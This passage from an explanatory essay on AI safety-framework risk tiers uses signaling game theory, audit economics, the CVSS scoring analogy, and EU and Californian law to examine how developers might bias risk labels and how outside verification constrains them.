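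The timing of a revision affects how much it should worry outsiders. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next tier so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skills to steal a model. It explained that the main biological threat came from many users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new reasoning or the approaching release caused the change.

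A developer can reduce this problem by applying a looser cutoff only to models whose training starts after the change. It could also report each new model's label under both the old and new rules for a year, so readers can see which labels the revision changed. Stricter cutoffs can apply immediately, since a developer gains little by inventing a reason to restrict its own product.

People inside each company currently make the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind its thresholds, while the company's leadership makes the final decisions about safeguards. The GovAI analysis of Google DeepMind's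 framework criticizes it for not specifying who makes which decisions or who can block a release.

With a shared limit, no single company would make the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported Jakub Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, as a common metric. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. As Constantin (2026) describes it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on limits and have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Each step would then be a tier with its own action. Perplexity is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but it has the weakness Kaplan noted in pretraining loss, so a common limit would need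 other measures too.

### When the developer wants a lower label

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they may want others to underestimate the risk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed person sends a message that nobody can verify, and sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The listener knows the sender's bias and allows for it.

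Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer knows the exact value, but a regulator sees only the model's label and estimates its risk as the average for models with that label. The regulator wants the estimate to match the true risk, while the developer wants it to be 0.1 lower. Each party's loss is the squared difference between the actual estimate and the one it wants.

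Without any bias, the best two tiers have a boundary at 0.5, and the regulator judges models in the lower tier to have a risk of 0.25 and those in the upper tier 0.75. A developer whose model has a risk of 0.55 wants it judged as 0.45, which is 0.20 from the lower tier's value and 0.30 from the upper tier's. The developer therefore chooses the lower label, as does every developer whose model has a risk below 0.6.

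The regulator learns that the lower label covers risks up to 0.6 and starts to judge it as 0.3, while its judgement of the upper label rises to 0.8. Developers with risks up to 0.65 then prefer the lower label. The boundary keeps rising in ever smaller steps towards 0.7, where the two judgements are 0.35 and 0.85. A developer with a risk of exactly 0.7 wants a judgement of 0.6, which is halfway between them, so it prefers neither label. This is Lloyd's midpoint condition with the developer's bias of 0.1 added.

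Three tiers can't be credible with this bias. Let l and u be the boundaries on either side of a boundary b. The average judgements for the neighbouring tiers are (l + b)/2 and (b + u)/2, and b − 0.1 must be halfway between them. Rearranging gives

(b − l) − (u − b) = 0.4.

Each tier therefore has to be wider than the one above it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Even if the top tier had almost no width, three tiers would need a total width of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8, or 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 wide.

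| Developer's bias | Most tiers that are credible | Widths, from lowest tier to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.26 down to 0.02 |

If a regulator asks a strongly biased developer to sort scores into ten tiers and doesn't verify the result, the developer will use the labels in a way that distinguishes only one or two groups. The developer's bias therefore limits how many tiers are worth having, as does the number of useful actions.

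The bias probably depends on what the label triggers. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite partly by saying that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached, because they would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A stricter response at a tier can therefore make the label less informative, unless someone else can check it.

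A developer may also want to look more capable when it is raising money. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public statement can be credible even if neither audience would have believed it in private, because the speaker has opposing incentives. A public label may be more credible for this reason if both investors and regulators read it. Anthropic's declaration in its share filing had both audiences, and American securities law also penalizes materially false statements in such documents.

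Crawford and Sobel's numbers depend on simplifications. Real developers don't know the exact risk, regulators can only guess at the bias, and a company that issues many labels has a reputation to protect. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. In *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2017), Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici proved that with a bias of this kind, every stable arrangement for a single quantity is equivalent to a quantizer, whatever the quantity's distribution.

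They also found that if the sender can commit to a reporting rule in advance, every stable arrangement reveals everything the sender knows. The developer can also benefit from such a commitment. In the example with a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 with the boundary at 0.7. That loss would fall to 0.031 if it could commit to an honest boundary at 0.5, and to 0.010 if it could commit to reporting exact scores honestly. The regulator corrects for the bias on average, so the developer gains nothing overall from biasing its labels and loses because they are less precise.

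Engineers have also studied senders who commit to a labeling rule but have only a few labels and different aims from the reader's. *Optimal Strategic Quantizer Design via Dynamic Programming* (Anand and Akyol, 2022) finds the sender's best boundaries with the same kind of step-by-step search that finds exact least-squares groups. Those boundaries may not be the best for the reader, so a regulator has a reason to choose the cutoffs itself even when the developer promises to follow them.

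#### What audits and verified scores change

An audit can make an honest boundary stable. With the boundary at 0.5, the developer who gains most from choosing the wrong label has a risk just above 0.5. The lower label reduces its loss from 0.1225 to 0.0225, a gain of 0.10. If an auditor checks one label in five and always detects a false one, a penalty of 0.50 cancels this gain. If the auditor detects only half of the false labels it checks, the penalty has to be 1.00.

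Verified scores go further, because the developer can withhold a score but can't change it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding a bad score may not hide it either. Suppose all developers want to look as safe as possible, but none publishes a score. Readers assume an average risk of 0.5, so developers with lower risks publish. Readers then assume the remaining risks lie between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so developers with risks below 0.75 publish too. This continues until readers assume that any model without a published score is among the most dangerous. The argument requires readers to know that a score exists, and publishing it to cost almost nothing.

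Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* (2018) that coarse labels can be more informative than exact ones when taking part is expensive. If developers' safety ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a public certificate costs the equivalent of 0.4 rating points, exact grades attract only developers above 0.8. A developer at 0.8 gains just 0.4 over the average of 0.4 for those without certificates, which only covers the cost. With a pass mark of 0.5, passing raises the public's estimate of a developer's rating from 0.25 to 0.75, so everyone above the mark applies. The average squared error in the public's estimates is 0.043 with exact grades and 0.021 with pass or fail. This advantage disappears if the law requires every developer to take part.

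Auditors can confirm a score by rerunning the test, but it is harder to confirm what the score means, because the developer may have chosen an easy test or put little effort into elicitation. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its risk conclusions were correct. Outside reviews of its Risk Reports do cover the reasoning. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

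The experts in the 2024 survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean score 1.56). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54). They preferred that accredited third parties do the verification (1.28), rather than government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

### Publishing the score with the label

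Software security has used scores and labels together for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. A published rating normally includes a line of abbreviations recording the judgements behind the score, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether they need an account.

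Someone who reads only the labels can't tell that a flaw rated 6.9 is almost as severe as one rated 7.0. With the scores, a hospital that has time to repair only three High flaws can start with the worst, and a bank can use its own cutoff of 8. Readers who disagree with one of the judgements behind a score can change it and recalculate. The labels are still useful for quick decisions and for people who don't know the scale.

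Under version 2 of CVSS, the US National Vulnerability Database labelled all scores from 7.0 to 10 High. Version 3 added a Critical tier for scores of 9.0 and above. The database had kept the numerical scores, so anyone could find the old High flaws that scored at least 9.0. But they couldn't just relabel those flaws Critical, because version 3 also changed the scoring formula. An AI developer that revises a test would face the same problem, so it should keep the individual answers as well as the total where it can do so safely.

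For an AI model, a useful entry would give the label, the score and its margin of error, the cutoff, the version of the model tested, and how the evaluator treated refusals. OpenAI's system cards already contain much of this information for biology. The entry wouldn't measure overall risk, because it would omit the number of attackers and the strength of other defences. FIRST warns that CVSS base scores, which omit the same information, measure severity and not risk.

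### What European and Californian law require

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they are expected to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though the definitions may also use other factors such as estimates of risk. Companies may use different criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

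The Code requires at least one tier above the highest the model has reached. A company whose model is already in its top tier, as Astra is for cybersecurity, would have to define another, even if it had no distinct response ready for it. Such a tier can still be useful if reaching it means that the company must stop and design a response. Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached.

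Companies may revise their frameworks under the Code, but they must give each revision a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Signatories must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. An argument-based policy such as Anthropic's doesn't obviously meet the requirement for measurable tiers, and Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) did the same in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

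California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a set amount of training computation to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the law, these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so developers choose how many tiers to have and where to put the cutoffs.

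SB 53 makes false labels more costly. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so it may not outweigh the cost of delaying a major model. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, such as moving a cutoff or removing a tier, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
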